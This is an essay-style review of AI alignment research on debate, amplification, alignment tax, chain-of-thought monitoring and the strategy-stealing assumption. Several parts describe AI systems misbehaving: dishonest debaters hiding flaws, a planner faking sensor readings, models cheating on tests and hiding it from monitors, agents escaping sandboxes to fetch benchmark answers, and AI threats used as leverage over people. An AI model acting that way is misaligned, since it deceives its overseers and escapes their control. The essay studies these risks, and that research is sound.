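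If each answer is independently right 99 percent of the time, there is a 96 percent chance that all four on the path are right, compared with 21 percent for the whole tree. This makes debate look better than it is, because the path isn't random. A dishonest debater will steer towards questions that the judge is likely to get wrong, while an honest one has to steer towards the opponent's mistake. If one of the 125 answers at the bottom is false and Bob doesn't know which, he has a 1 in 125 chance of reaching it.

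### Flaws that nobody can find

Elizabeth Barnes and Christiano ran into this difficulty when they had people debate physics problems. Their 2020 report, *Debate update*, describes dishonest tactics and the rules the two devised to counter them. For instance, a debater could make a vague statement and decide later what it had meant. Their remedy was cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a saved copy of the debater that doesn't know how the debate continued. But they had no remedy for what they called "obfuscated arguments".

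Suppose Alice has to defend a false claim, F. She picks another claim, A, that seems about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these must be false, but nobody can tell which without knowing whether A is true. She can defend each of them in the same way, which produces four claims, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims and still only one is false, so a judge who checks one at random will almost certainly find nothing wrong.

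Barnes and Christiano illustrated the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. Alice claims that it has no prime factors. She picks a number X and argues that there are no factors below X and none above it. Bob can run a standard test that proves factors exist, so he knows Alice is wrong. But to say reliably which half of her argument is false, he would need to be able to factor the number, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time.

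A judge might well become suspicious of that argument. The physics arguments were harder to dismiss, because honest ones were also long and could fail at any of many steps. In some honest arguments, the judge would have needed to be at least 99 percent sure about a single step to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to expect of a judge.

If a debater can deceive the judge in a few sentences, and refuting them takes an impossible computation, training will reward deception. The judge could refuse to accept any long argument, but the agent would have to give up every plan that needs one, while an unaligned competitor could still use those plans. The plan for aligned AI therefore works only if honesty doesn't take much more computing power than dishonesty.

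Barnes and Christiano concluded that realistic debaters can establish only what they could have proved by writing out the whole argument and having someone check it. In complexity terms, this reduces debate from PSPACE to MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who can also flip coins. They thought many important decisions could not be settled this way. For example, an expert's long experience may justify 90 percent confidence in a claim, even if the expert has no argument for it that an outsider could check step by step.

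Amplification has the same weakness. A person may split a question into parts that the model can't answer, and people can't always tell whether this has happened without working through the whole tree of subquestions.

### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoided obfuscation by adding a rule that Alice must write down her complete reasoning, in steps that a person could check. Bob points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can always find a mistake if there is one, because he can go through all the steps.

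They proved that if a task takes T steps, the honest debater needs only about T × log T steps to win, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays the same no matter how long the task is. This version of the theorem assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question.

A second theorem allows for disagreement among people. Suppose an AI is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and it leaves out one study as badly flawed. It must also predict what share of people would agree, say three quarters. If its opponent objects, human raters look at the study, and the AI wins if the share who agree is close enough to its prediction. A true claim then wins at least 60 percent of the time and a false one at most 40 percent, and repeating the debate makes the result more reliable.

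This theorem requires that small changes in human opinion have only a limited effect on the conclusion. If the chance of a particular answer to any question changes by a small amount, the chance of reaching the conclusion may change by at most K times as much. The number of human judgments grows with K², so there is no saving on tasks where K grows with the number of steps. Even with K fixed at 1, the paper's procedure calls for about 20 million human opinions on the disputed step, although proofs often use much larger figures than are needed in practice.

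A more basic limitation is that this kind of debate needs a complete argument short enough to write down. An AI that recognizes a good design at a glance may have no such argument, and then the debate can't reward it for being right. The debaters must also be very good at predicting human judgments.

### Letting Bob be unsure

The 2025 protocol, called prover-estimator debate, goes back to exploring a single path, but Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks a probability she thinks is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that sub-claim. She earns points if she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and more points for larger errors.

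Suppose one of Alice's five sub-claims is false and neither side knows which. Bob can give each a 20 percent chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, for which his estimate is only slightly off, so she gains little. She can't win because she doesn't know where the flaw is, although the same ignorance protected her in ordinary debate.

The main theorem has two parts, which depend on the number of levels in the argument, d, and a measure of its fragility, ρ. If each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρ × ε.

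- If Alice is honest, can answer all the sub-questions and has an argument with fragility ρ, she earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever Bob does.
- For any strategy Alice might use, some Bob can limit her average earnings to that same amount multiplied by the fraction of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error. This Bob needs only a limited amount of computation beyond Alice's, even if her sub-questions are impossibly hard.

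Alice therefore does best by answering correctly. Three of the authors found an error in the original proof's definition of stability and corrected it in the July 2026 revision.

Training takes far more debates when arguments are fragile. If a conclusion needs all five of its sub-claims to be true, ρ is 5. If any three are enough, ρ is 5/3. The number of debates needed to get a useful training signal grows roughly as ρᵈ, which for three levels is 125 in the first case and about 5 in the second. So the protocol saves many debates when the evidence overlaps, but none when every step is essential, as in a mathematical proof.

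Bob can defeat a fragile argument by giving low probabilities to many of its parts, even if the argument is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, because the protocol can't distinguish true fragile arguments from false ones. But this caution puts a contender at a disadvantage whenever a competitor acts on a fragile argument that happens to be correct. The researchers suggest that debaters could give machine-checked proofs of mathematical claims and use the protocol for everything else.

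The theorem also leaves Bob's compute requirements rather uncertain. The upper limit on his size includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of sub-claims at each step. For five sub-claims this factor is 32,768, far more than the tenfold slowdown that worried Christiano. The compute actually needed may be far below the limit, and most of it is for training, but nobody has shown that it is small. The proof also doesn't provide a way to train Bob, because its procedure for constructing him requires already knowing the right answers.

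### Doubts about having an opponent at all

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate needs two equally capable AIs, at least one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. They designed ways for a judge to check a single AI instead. In one, the judge checks a sample of the human judgments behind a result. This works if the result would stay the same even when a small fraction of those judgments were wrong. If the result can withstand errors in 1 percent of them, the judge needs to check on the order of a hundred. Like prover-estimator debate, this method works best for conclusions that don't depend on every detail.

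*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) also finds, through mathematical analysis, that having debaters compete can work less well than having them cooperate, and that slightly unreliable verdicts can disproportionately damage what the system learns. The finding about verdicts is a serious concern for a method designed around human judges.

### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outlined one for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. Their example is a slightly superhuman agent that does AI research in a sealed data centre. It works for perhaps 12 hours on a task that would take a person one or two weeks, then sends out a report, and its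 developers reset the data centre. The main danger they consider is that the agent might sabotage the research, for instance by inventing results.

The case depends on four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as it can. The chief threat is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain successful strategies so that training won't reinforce them. The researchers had some ideas for ruling this out but no reliable method.
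2. An agent that plays well gives mostly correct answers. This requires a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments, for which they hoped to use prover-estimator debate. It also requires judges without systematic biases, since further training doesn't average those out.
3. The agent stays honest while people use it. Debates about its answers and actions would continue, on questions such as whether this is the right next step, and the developers would keep retraining it on the verdicts.
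4. The remaining errors can't add up to a disaster. If the agent takes 1,000 actions and 1 percent of them are bad, the developers should expect about ten bad actions, so successful sabotage must require many more than that.

In his talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau (2025) presented this as a compromise between testing a model on examples and proving that it always behaves well. Mathematicians would prove that a fully trained debater is honest, and experiments would show that training had reached that point. Buhl and her co-authors concluded that the overall argument was not strong with the techniques available in 2025. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases more generally for focusing on justifying a system after it has been developed. Engineers in established safety-critical industries use safety cases to reduce hazards throughout a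 system's life.

The sealed data centre suits the research assistant in Dai's list much better than it suits the contender. A contender works in the outside world, where a single payment, contract or military order might do irreversible harm. Buhl and colleagues acknowledged that their third and fourth claims fail in such settings, because retraining comes too late to undo a catastrophic action. One of their ideas is to have the agent propose many possible actions and to screen them before it carries one out, though this would slow it down.

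## What counts as matching an unaligned competitor

Either amplification or debate could produce an agent that is trustworthy but slower, weaker or more expensive than a rival. How much this matters depends on the rival, and nobody knows what the best unaligned AI will look like. Christiano therefore picked specific designs, which he called benchmarks, that someone could build without solving alignment. For each, he asked how it would cause trouble and whether a safe variant could do the same work. He described one of these benchmarks in March 2018.

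### A planner that learns what people like

This benchmark plans ahead by search and learns its goals from human ratings. Its designers train three systems at the same time:

- A world model predicts what the AI will observe after a given sequence of actions.
- A reward model predicts how highly people would rate a sequence of actions and the observations expected to follow. People rate the sequences that look most promising to the AI, and the reward model learns from their ratings.
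- A policy and value function propose the next action and estimate how well things will go afterwards.

The AI combines search and learning the way AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero do. Those programs got their simulator and score from the rules of the game, but this AI has to learn a world model and a reward model instead. Its search tries out courses of action in the world model and scores them with the reward model. Christiano thought that with very powerful networks, this AI could plausibly outcompete humans decisively.

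He also thought it would be unsafe, most obviously because of its objective, which is to find plans whose predicted observations will look good to people. Suppose the AI runs a chemical plant that raters monitor through cameras and sensors. It can get high ratings by running the plant well or by controlling what the cameras and sensors show. Christiano expected the second to be much easier in general, because the real world constrains a plant far more than a picture of one. Raters who understood every action could spot the tampering, but they won't understand complicated plans. For example, the AI might cooperate with an outside attacker who corrupts a sensor. The search is well suited to finding such tricks because it examines a huge number of plans and keeps the ones that score well.

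Raters who try to reward plans that keep humans in control can only tell whether humans seem to be in control, and a strong search can exploit even a small gap between appearance and reality. Judging whether a plan's outcome is good would require them to have reliable opinions about an entire world in the distant future.

Bad generalization would be a problem even if the ratings were perfect. Many networks would do equally well in the situations that came up in training, and some of them would pursue the wrong goals. A network can improve its score by getting closer to what people want or by learning that looking helpful is to its advantage. Christiano expected some of each, so the resulting AI would have somewhat wrong goals and would behave well as long as that served them. If circumstances changed, many copies might stop behaving well at once, and people might be unable to recover if the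 copies already had important responsibilities.

The reward model can generalize badly too, by giving a high score to a terrible outcome that nobody has rated. People can usually correct this by rating the outcome and training on it. Christiano worried that if errors are very hard to remove and people keep making them harder for the AI to reach, the AI might end up able to reach the remaining errors only by overpowering people.

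### The aligned counterpart

Christiano hoped to build an AI that is nearly as good as this benchmark but never does anything terrible. The search and the world model can stay mostly unchanged, which is important because they let the AI find plans no person would think of. The changes are to the ratings and to how the networks are trained.

In the aligned version, the person who rates a plan works with AI assistants, as in amplification. The person can ask why the planner prefers an action, what else the action would cause and whether it would affect the sensors. This addresses the bad objective, but only if the assistants understand everything about the plan that the planner does.

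Christiano wanted to address bad generalization by combining three techniques: inspecting a network's internal workings, searching for situations in which it behaves badly, and verification, which tries to prove limits on what the network can do. He had described the first two to Yudkowsky. Rohin Shah thought addressing bad generalization was the hardest part. Even if researchers solved every robustness problem they were then working on, he couldn't see how that would make an agent trained by amplification robust.

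Christiano also hadn't settled what behaviour these techniques should rule out. His leading candidate was incorrigible behaviour, a standard that would still allow ordinary mistakes.

In an essay from February 2017, he had set three conditions for calling an aligned AI competitive:

1. Its developers don't have to do extra engineering for each new kind of task in order to align it.
2. It doesn't need much more data or computation.
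3. Alignment doesn't force developers to use particular techniques or avoid others.

He also gave a more exact test, under which the share of resources spent on alignment should fall towards zero as AI systems become more powerful. A method that always adds 10 units of computation would pass, because it adds 10 percent to a system that takes 100 units but only 0.1 percent to one that takes 10,000. A method that always doubles the computation needed would fail, however good the resulting AI is.

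The third condition matters because a lab might align its current networks with almost no loss of competitiveness, and then someone could invent a better kind of network that its method doesn't work on. The lab would have to choose between using an older design and using one it can't align. If each advance requires new alignment research, the aligned version will always come later, with a delay that depends on how hard the research is. Christiano wanted a general alignment method for this reason, but one may not exist. He thought ongoing alignment research would be acceptable if it took modest effort compared with capabilities research, though he considered it easy to be too optimistic about this.

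### Performance, cost and date

"Competitive" can mean several things. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, distinguished three:

- Performance: how well a system does the relevant tasks compared with its rivals.
- Cost: how much it costs to build and run compared with them.
- Date: how soon someone can build it compared with them.

Which of these matters most depends on how the future unfolds. Kokotajlo imagined a project whose AI improves so fast that whoever starts first takes control. In that case, a rival whose system is twice as capable at half the price but takes 100 days longer to build loses. If billions of AIs instead take over the world economy gradually over several decades, a 100-day delay hardly matters, and the systems with the best combination of performance and price win. In a long political struggle between a few powerful factions, each wants the most capable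 AI advisers it can get, at almost any price.

Kokotajlo's "hot take" was that amplification is reasonably competitive on date but less so on cost and performance. Christiano replied in the comments on *three kinds of competitiveness* that amplification is meant to come within about 10 percent of an unaligned competitor on both cost and performance. But he added that the best existing implementation was neither competitive nor able to stay aligned as it scaled up.

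Evan Hubinger, who researches what goals trained networks end up with, preferred two categories. Training competitiveness is how hard it is to train a system to succeed at its objective. Performance competitiveness (originally "objective competitiveness") is how useful the system would be if it did succeed. The split makes it easier to see what to fix, since a scheme with poor training competitiveness needs a better training process, and one with poor performance competitiveness needs a more ambitious objective. Training competitiveness roughly combines Kokotajlo's cost and date, but it leaves out the cost of running the system afterwards. Kokotajlo expected running costs to matter much less than the costs of building the system, but the rise of AI monitoring has made that assumption look doubtful.

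Christiano usually combined performance and cost, because a developer can often improve one by giving up some of the other. He would describe a system as competitive "with X% overhead". Kokotajlo objected that the relative value of performance and cost varies too much. Doubling an AI's intelligence might be worth as much as cutting its price to a quarter in the gradual economic scenario, but to a hundredth in the struggle between factions. A safety method that makes an AI slightly less intelligent could therefore be acceptable in the first scenario but leave its developer far behind in the second.

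An aligned AI can also fall behind because of how it behaves. Kokotajlo pointed out that at least one unaligned AI will be willing to cut ethical corners that aligned AIs won't cut. Better training doesn't remove this disadvantage, although he thought it plausible that cutting corners gains little.

### The cost of occasional checks

Christiano made his most detailed case for a small alignment tax in an essay on Arbital, a website for explanations of mathematics and AI alignment. The essay describes an agent that learns to take the actions its overseer would approve of. The overseer may need far longer to judge an action than the agent took to choose it, but, as with debate, this extra time is needed only in training.

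Let A be the overseer's score for an action and V the action's real value to the user. The agent never sees V. But if A and V have the same expected value for every action, given any evidence the agent could have, then an agent that maximizes A chooses the same actions as one that maximizes V. The overseer can be wrong about some things, as long as it takes account of everything the agent can find out. Christiano thought this was realistic, since the overseer has more time and several assistants as capable as the agent.

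The remaining expense is that of computing A during training. Suppose a cheaper reward R is available, such as the money the agent earned. The agent receives R in every trial. In a randomly chosen fraction ε of the trials, the overseer also works out A, and the agent receives a correction of (A − R)/ε. Its average reward is then

R + ε × (A − R)/ε = A.

Say an action earns R = 8, but the overseer notices that the agent misled a customer and gives the action A = 5. With ε = 0.05, the overseer checks one trial in 20. The agent gets 8 in each of the 19 unchecked trials and 8 − 3/0.05 = −52 in the checked one. The average is 5, the same as if the overseer had checked every trial.

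But the rewards are noisy. Their variance is (A − R)² × (1 − ε)/ε = 9 × 19 = 171, and the noisier the reward, the more trials the agent needs to learn the same thing. Christiano's remedy was to train another model to predict the overseer's score and to use its prediction in place of R. If it predicts 5.5, the correction is −10, the average is still 5, and the variance drops to 0.25 × 19 = 4.75. Counting only this source of noise, the agent now needs 1/36 as many trials.

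How hard that predictor is to train depends on how complicated people's preferences are, not on how difficult the task is, so Christiano hoped the overhead would be a roughly fixed amount. He also suggested the overseer could choose the most informative actions to check, and that a strong agent would need few checks because it could predict their results.

The calculation looks less favorable once it includes the work of checking. Christiano imagined the overseer spending several hours on a decision that took the agent a minute, and consulting its assistants hundreds of times. Suppose that one check takes as much work as 200 ordinary trials. Checking one trial in 20 then multiplies the total work of training by 11. To keep the extra work to 10 percent, the overseer can check only one trial in 2,000. If the prediction is off by 0.5, the variance then rises to about 500. Bringing it back down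 to 4.75 requires a prediction within about 0.05 of the overseer's score, which is ten times as accurate.

Infrequent checks also do little to prevent rare disasters, because the correction works on average, over many similar actions. If the agent does something catastrophic that the predictor fails to recognize, the chance that nobody checks that trial is 1,999 in 2,000. Christiano acknowledged that the need to handle adversarial errors, more than any limit on how fast an agent can learn, determines how often the overseer has to check. So even if the method could produce ordinary good behaviour with little oversight, we would still know almost nothing about how much oversight it takes to prevent catastrophes.

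Christiano didn't think the overhead had to be zero. He suspected society could coordinate well enough to cope if aligned AI were 10 percent more expensive, or perhaps even twice as expensive. He still aimed for zero, because he expected many designs with apparently minor inefficiencies to turn out completely impractical. It is also fairly easy to see whether a method restricts what developers can do, but very hard to predict how much a restriction will cost them.

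The same essay also argues that anyone who can build an aligned AI only 10 percent as efficient as its unaligned rival can then build an efficient aligned one, by using the slow AI as the overseer and training a faster agent on its judgments. This is distillation again, so it works only if the faster agent acquires the slow one's motives.

### Does a competitive AI have to start out unsafe?

In *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment* (2019), Kokotajlo argued that schemes like amplification and debate leave developers with a choice between two bad plans. He assumed that the most capable AI will come from applying the best algorithms to the best objectives and training environments, and that leaving out any of these will make an AI much less capable.

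Suppose that the best known way to reach general intelligence is to train huge networks on a varied collection of video games. A developer who wants a debater could train a network from scratch to win debates, but it would learn in a poorer environment and be much worse at finding the truth than an AI trained on the games. Or the developer could train the network on the games and then retrain it to debate, but by then it might have its own goals and might pretend to accept the new ones. Kokotajlo concluded that, to compete, developers would have to deliberately create a misaligned AI and then hope to align it.

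Hubinger replied that amplification and debate rely on the assumption that learning from language is enough. He argued that text contains enough structure to teach all the high-level thinking anyone needs, and that a model that has learned only from language should be good enough for the main job of the first highly advanced AI, which will be to help build the next one. He thought the assumption was probably correct but that people should state it more openly.

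Christiano doubted that predicting existing text would be enough, but he didn't think his approach needed it to be. He proposed training an agent and a question-answerer together from the start, so that the question-answerer always knows what the agent knows. If the agent is trained alone first, it may come to understand things that a question-answerer added later can't explain, and then nobody can give it a good reward.

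Kokotajlo asked whether AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, would have become nearly as good if it had learned to answer questions at the same time. Christiano split this into two empirical questions. The first was whether there is a network that plays StarCraft and answers questions about what it knows, but is only slightly larger than one that just plays. He thought this was reasonably likely and called it a key premise of the whole project. The second was whether training can find that network in only slightly more time, to which he said "probably yes".

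Kokotajlo later added that his doubts had been partly excessive, because models trained to predict text probably don't have their own goals or understand their own situation. This weakens the dilemma for the first stage of training. But developers now follow that stage with a lot of reinforcement learning, which is much closer to what he had in mind.

Shah doubted that a good outcome requires an alignment method that is competitive, keeps working as AI improves and holds up in the worst case, though such a method would be enough. Researchers might spend years trying to guarantee that an AI never fails catastrophically, and neither succeed nor find out why they can't, while the systems people actually build turn out to be reliable enough. Christiano again answered that a clear proof of impossibility would also be valuable. Shah was pessimistic about finding such proofs by conceptual argument,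 but he was less confident in this view.

Both positions are reasonable, because they concern different decisions. A strict standard helps researchers choose what to work on, since it exposes weaknesses early. But it is a poor guide to whether a particular AI will lose to its rivals, which depends on how large the tax is and how much of a tax the rivals are willing to accept.

### Agents trained on checkable results

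Today, the strongest unaligned competitor would probably be a language model rather than Christiano's planner. Such a model would be trained by reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as writing programs that have to pass tests. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) contrasts this training with earlier methods, which shaped models almost entirely with material that people had written or judged. A test that rewards only the result doesn't require the model's reasoning to make sense to anyone.

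These models usually reason in a written chain of thought before they act, and a person or another AI can read it for signs of misbehaviour. A model's monitorability is how well this works. A monitorable model can still be misaligned, but it is easier to correct, and researchers have begun to measure the trade-offs of preserving monitorability.

At first, keeping a model's reasoning readable seemed to take almost no extra work. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rate whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contained every step needed to reach the answer. Several leading models scored highly without special training for it. The researchers warned that their method doesn't test models deliberately trying to avoid detection.

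However, *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports a weak and inconsistent relationship between monitorability and ability in models trained on checkable results. One small model became highly monitorable after training on following instructions, but its performance dropped substantially.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer estimate of the tradeoff. Long reasoning is expensive, so developers have an incentive to shorten it. When the researchers trained an open model with 120 billion parameters to reason more briefly, its monitorability on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on a scale from 0 to 4.

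They then tried to repair the damage. The model wrote several chains of thought for each question, and a chain earned more reward when its answer was more likely after that chain than after the others. If an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and averages 0.2 across the group, the reward is the natural logarithm of 0.8/0.2, or about 1.4, divided by the length of the answer. Training concentrated on the least informative chains, with a penalty for changing which answers follow from a given chain. This discouraged the model from developing a private code.

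| Test | Lost monitorability recovered | Savings in reasoning length kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 56% | 80% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 42% | 82% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 24% | 73% |

On the science questions, the developer gives up a fifth of the savings to recover somewhat more than half of the monitorability. The tradeoff is worse in mathematics. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro and AIME stayed the same or improved, so the tax was mostly longer reasoning.

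In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues repaired a small model that had learned to cheat on programming tests and hide it from a monitor. Before the repair, the model cheated on 86 percent of the problems and solved 11 percent properly. Afterward, it cheated on 27 percent and solved 49 percent. The share of cheating that the monitor caught rose from 1 percent to 37 percent, with few false alarms. The repaired model was easier to monitor and did better work, but only in comparison with a model that had already learned to cheat.

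These disadvantages could grow if the technology changes. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* discusses experimental models that reason more in internal numbers and less in words. If such models became much more capable, a developer who insisted on readable reasoning would have to avoid them, and Christiano's third condition would fail.

### OpenAI's delays in 2026

OpenAI, a leading developer, reports in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring its models adds roughly 20 percent to the inference computation (the computation used to run models) that the monitoring covers. The company greatly expanded this monitoring after an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Detectors examine a model's internal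 activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which read the model's actions and reasoning.

That is between the 10 percent and the doubling that Christiano thought society could tolerate. But his argument that the tax would be small relied on restricting oversight to training, whereas this monitoring continues for as long as the AI runs and grows with its use. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI won't charge customers for the monitoring and didn't disclose how much of its total computation it monitors. If it monitored half, total computation would increase by about 10 percent.

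OpenAI also accepted delay. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while it improved security and monitoring. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold longer. The company wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

The next pause began after an incident on September 20. An agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* describes how the agent had guessed which benchmark its task came from, downloaded the benchmark's questions and searched them for an answer. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and stopped running them with tools. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI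 model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on October 1.

The company decided not to resume training the model involved, even though the reward had correctly penalized the behaviour. So a bad objective can't be the whole explanation. The model may have failed to generalize from what it had learned, as in the second of Christiano's two problems, or it may not have had enough training yet.

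Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, didn't join the August pause. It argued that its safeguards already prevented the behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). So a leading developer was willing to lose time while a competitor carried on, which the most pessimistic accounts of competition wouldn't predict. But the pauses were short, and neither company stopped developing AI. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought that OpenAI's effort looked genuine, and that how long it lasted would depend on market pressure and how hard alignment is to verify.

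We can't infer from these costs how expensive an aligned AI would be, since OpenAI incurred them largely because it couldn't be sure that its models were aligned. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI explained that it relies heavily on isolation during research because it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. It also wrote that its new requirements slow releases, and that it had held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. An AI that its developers could trust might need less isolation and monitoring, and so might be cheaper to develop than OpenAI's current models.

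A contender couldn't rely on isolation, and OpenAI's safeguards were imperfect even in the laboratory. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told the groups that it had fixed all the flaws affecting the safeguards it uses in practice.

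## How equal capability is supposed to protect human influence

Suppose alignment research succeeds and people can have aligned AIs as capable as any unaligned AI, but somebody still builds a few unaligned ones. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) imagined that these unaligned AIs control 1 percent of the world's resources and humans control the other 99 percent. He hoped that humans could then expect to decide how at least 99 percent of the universe's resources are eventually used.

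Rohin Shah wondered how the world would get into this position. He usually worried about futures in which nobody solves alignment, and he expected unaligned AIs to end up with most of the resources in those futures. But he could imagine the world getting into this position if progress were gradual, researchers had mostly solved alignment, and someone still built an unaligned AI by accident or out of malice.

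### A game with a hundred equal groups

The reasoning comes from Jessica Taylor, an alignment researcher, who proved a version of it in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In a unit-sum game, each player picks an action, and the players then divide a fixed total, such as all the resources in the universe. The division depends on their actions and can also depend on a fact nobody knows. Taylor assumed the game is symmetric, so a player's share depends on what everyone does and not on who the player is.

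Suppose unaligned AIs make up 1 percent of the players and follow some policy, which may involve chance. The humans form 99 groups, each the size of the AIs' group, and each human group independently follows the AIs' policy. All hundred groups are then in the same position, so each can expect 1 percent of the total, and the humans together can expect 99 percent. This holds whatever the unknown fact turns out to be, so the humans don't need better beliefs about it than the AIs have. They don't need to be better at keeping secrets either, because the 99 groups don't have to coordinate.

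For any whole number k above 1, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can expect at least that fraction of the total. In Christiano's example, k is 100.

Narrow majorities do less well, because some players may be left over when the majority splits into groups. Readers of Taylor's post gave an example. Five people each put a dollar into a pot and choose red or blue, and those who chose the less popular colour share the pot. Two allies choose one of each. If the other three all choose the same colour, they get nothing. Their best option is to split two and one, which earns them a total of $2.50, or half the pot, although they are 60 percent of the players.

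Taylor had reservations about applying the theorem to the real world. The humans have to know something about the AIs' policy before they can copy it. The best action also depends on a player's circumstances, since a group that owns a port can't get rich by the same steps as an AI that owns a mine. So the humans would have to copy the AI's method of turning its circumstances into resources, and she didn't think it was obvious how to identify that method from the AI's policy.

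### Why the influence has to be flexible

The real world isn't a symmetric game, so the conclusion carries over only if Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption holds. The assumption is that whatever an unaligned AI could do to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much flexible influence.

Flexible influence means resources and power that people can decide how to use later. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips already has a fixed use for any resources it gains. Humans don't yet know what they want in the long run, so a strategy that forced them to decide now would be a poor substitute for the AI's strategy.

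The assumption is plausible because plans with very different aims tend to begin the same way. Almost anyone who wants to shape the distant future will first want money, computers and security. For example, an aligned AI can run the same business as an unaligned one and pay the profits into a different bank account. *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf doesn't always require good priors*, an earlier post by Taylor, quotes Christiano as saying that his statement of the control problem only makes sense because different values share such subgoals. Without them, there would be no common measure of how well two AIs serve different values.

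Some strategies are harder to copy. In a parliament with obscure rules, one faction may find a manoeuvre that helps its own values and nobody else's. Christiano thought the other side might then need to be able to set up a different parliament, and he wasn't sure even this would be enough. Other strategies only work for large groups. If people prefer to collaborate with those who share their values, the majority gains more than the minority.

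The word "stealing" is misleading. It comes from game theory, where a player can use a strategy that was available to the opponent without first seeing the opponent use it. Christiano likewise pictured an aligned AI finding strategies itself, by a method as good as its rival's. If it instead spied on the rival and copied its moves, it would always be one step behind. Even with an equally good method, the aligned AI could lose to a surprise attack if attacking turns out to be much easier than defending.

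### Eleven ways it could fail

Christiano then listed eleven ways the assumption might be false. He thought the most important was a failure of alignment. If every smart AI that people can build wants to fill the universe with paperclips, then building one helps only people who want paperclips.

Two other items on the list resemble this one. Large institutions may work better when they pursue goals that are easy to measure, so those goals would gain influence and others would lose it. People's values also change from one generation to the next. A 16th-century noble with specific wishes for the future had no good way to make later generations share them. Christiano called this the most important way strategy-stealing has failed historically, but he worried about it perhaps ten times less than about other changes in values, because his own values came from the same process.

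Human vulnerability is also a problem, because an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips can threaten to release a plague or wreck the ecosystems people depend on. That AI is vulnerable too, since its machines rely on complicated infrastructure, but an aligned AI has more to protect. If the aligned AI's goal is to do whatever Paul wants, Paul has to stay alive long enough to work out what that is.

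An enemy could also change Paul's mind instead of attacking him. Paul could defend himself by talking to other people only under very controlled conditions, but many people would refuse to live that way. Even if no AI tried to manipulate anyone, some values may be easier to spread than others. Christiano imagined that it might be easier to convert people to a simple ideology, such as maximizing the complexity of the universe, than to a subtler one. He credited Dai with this point and considered it more important than physical fragility, partly because it matters before powerful AI exists.

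Threats are a particular problem for the majority. If 1 percent of agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it, the other 99 percent can't copy them. Such threats are impossible in Taylor's game because the total is fixed. Christiano was unsure how serious the problem was, but he could imagine it being a big deal. Lukas Finnveden, commenting on *The strategy-stealing assumption*, added that a small group has less reason to help pay for things that benefit everyone, such as a lower risk of extinction, and can spend the savings on gaining influence.

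Reckless agents have an advantage too, since an AI that doesn't care whether the world survives can use dangerous technologies that others avoid. Christiano thought this mattered less, because it seems much easier to wipe out humanity on purpose than by accident. Dai pointed out that some people do want everyone to die, for instance to end all suffering, and might build AIs that share this aim. Christiano agreed that they would have an advantage and that this might deserve its own place on the list.

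Unaligned AIs might also cooperate better than people. If their goals are easy to write down, they can agree on an explicit compromise and act as one very efficient coalition. People who don't yet know what they want can't do this as easily. Christiano suggested that people could pool their resources and hold a lottery for control of the pool, perhaps after leaving time to become wiser and strike bargains. They could also divide the proceeds fairly, or hold votes that could overrule certain uses. He thought these solutions were good enough. Dai was less sure, since coordination might stay hard even in the long run.

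Christiano also mentioned that civilizations like ours might exist inside simulations, though he saw no particular reason why this would favour one side.

The last item on his list is that people care about other things besides the distant future. Suppose the AIs spend all of their 1 percent on long-run influence, while humans spend a tenth of their 99 percent on it and enjoy the rest. The AIs' share of the influence is then

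1 / (1 + 9.9) ≈ 9.2 percent.

If humans spent only a hundredth, the AIs would have about half. Christiano described this as a one-time advantage that the majority might recover by taxing savers. In his view, the part of human preferences that concerns the long run starts out smaller, and strategy-stealing works normally after that.

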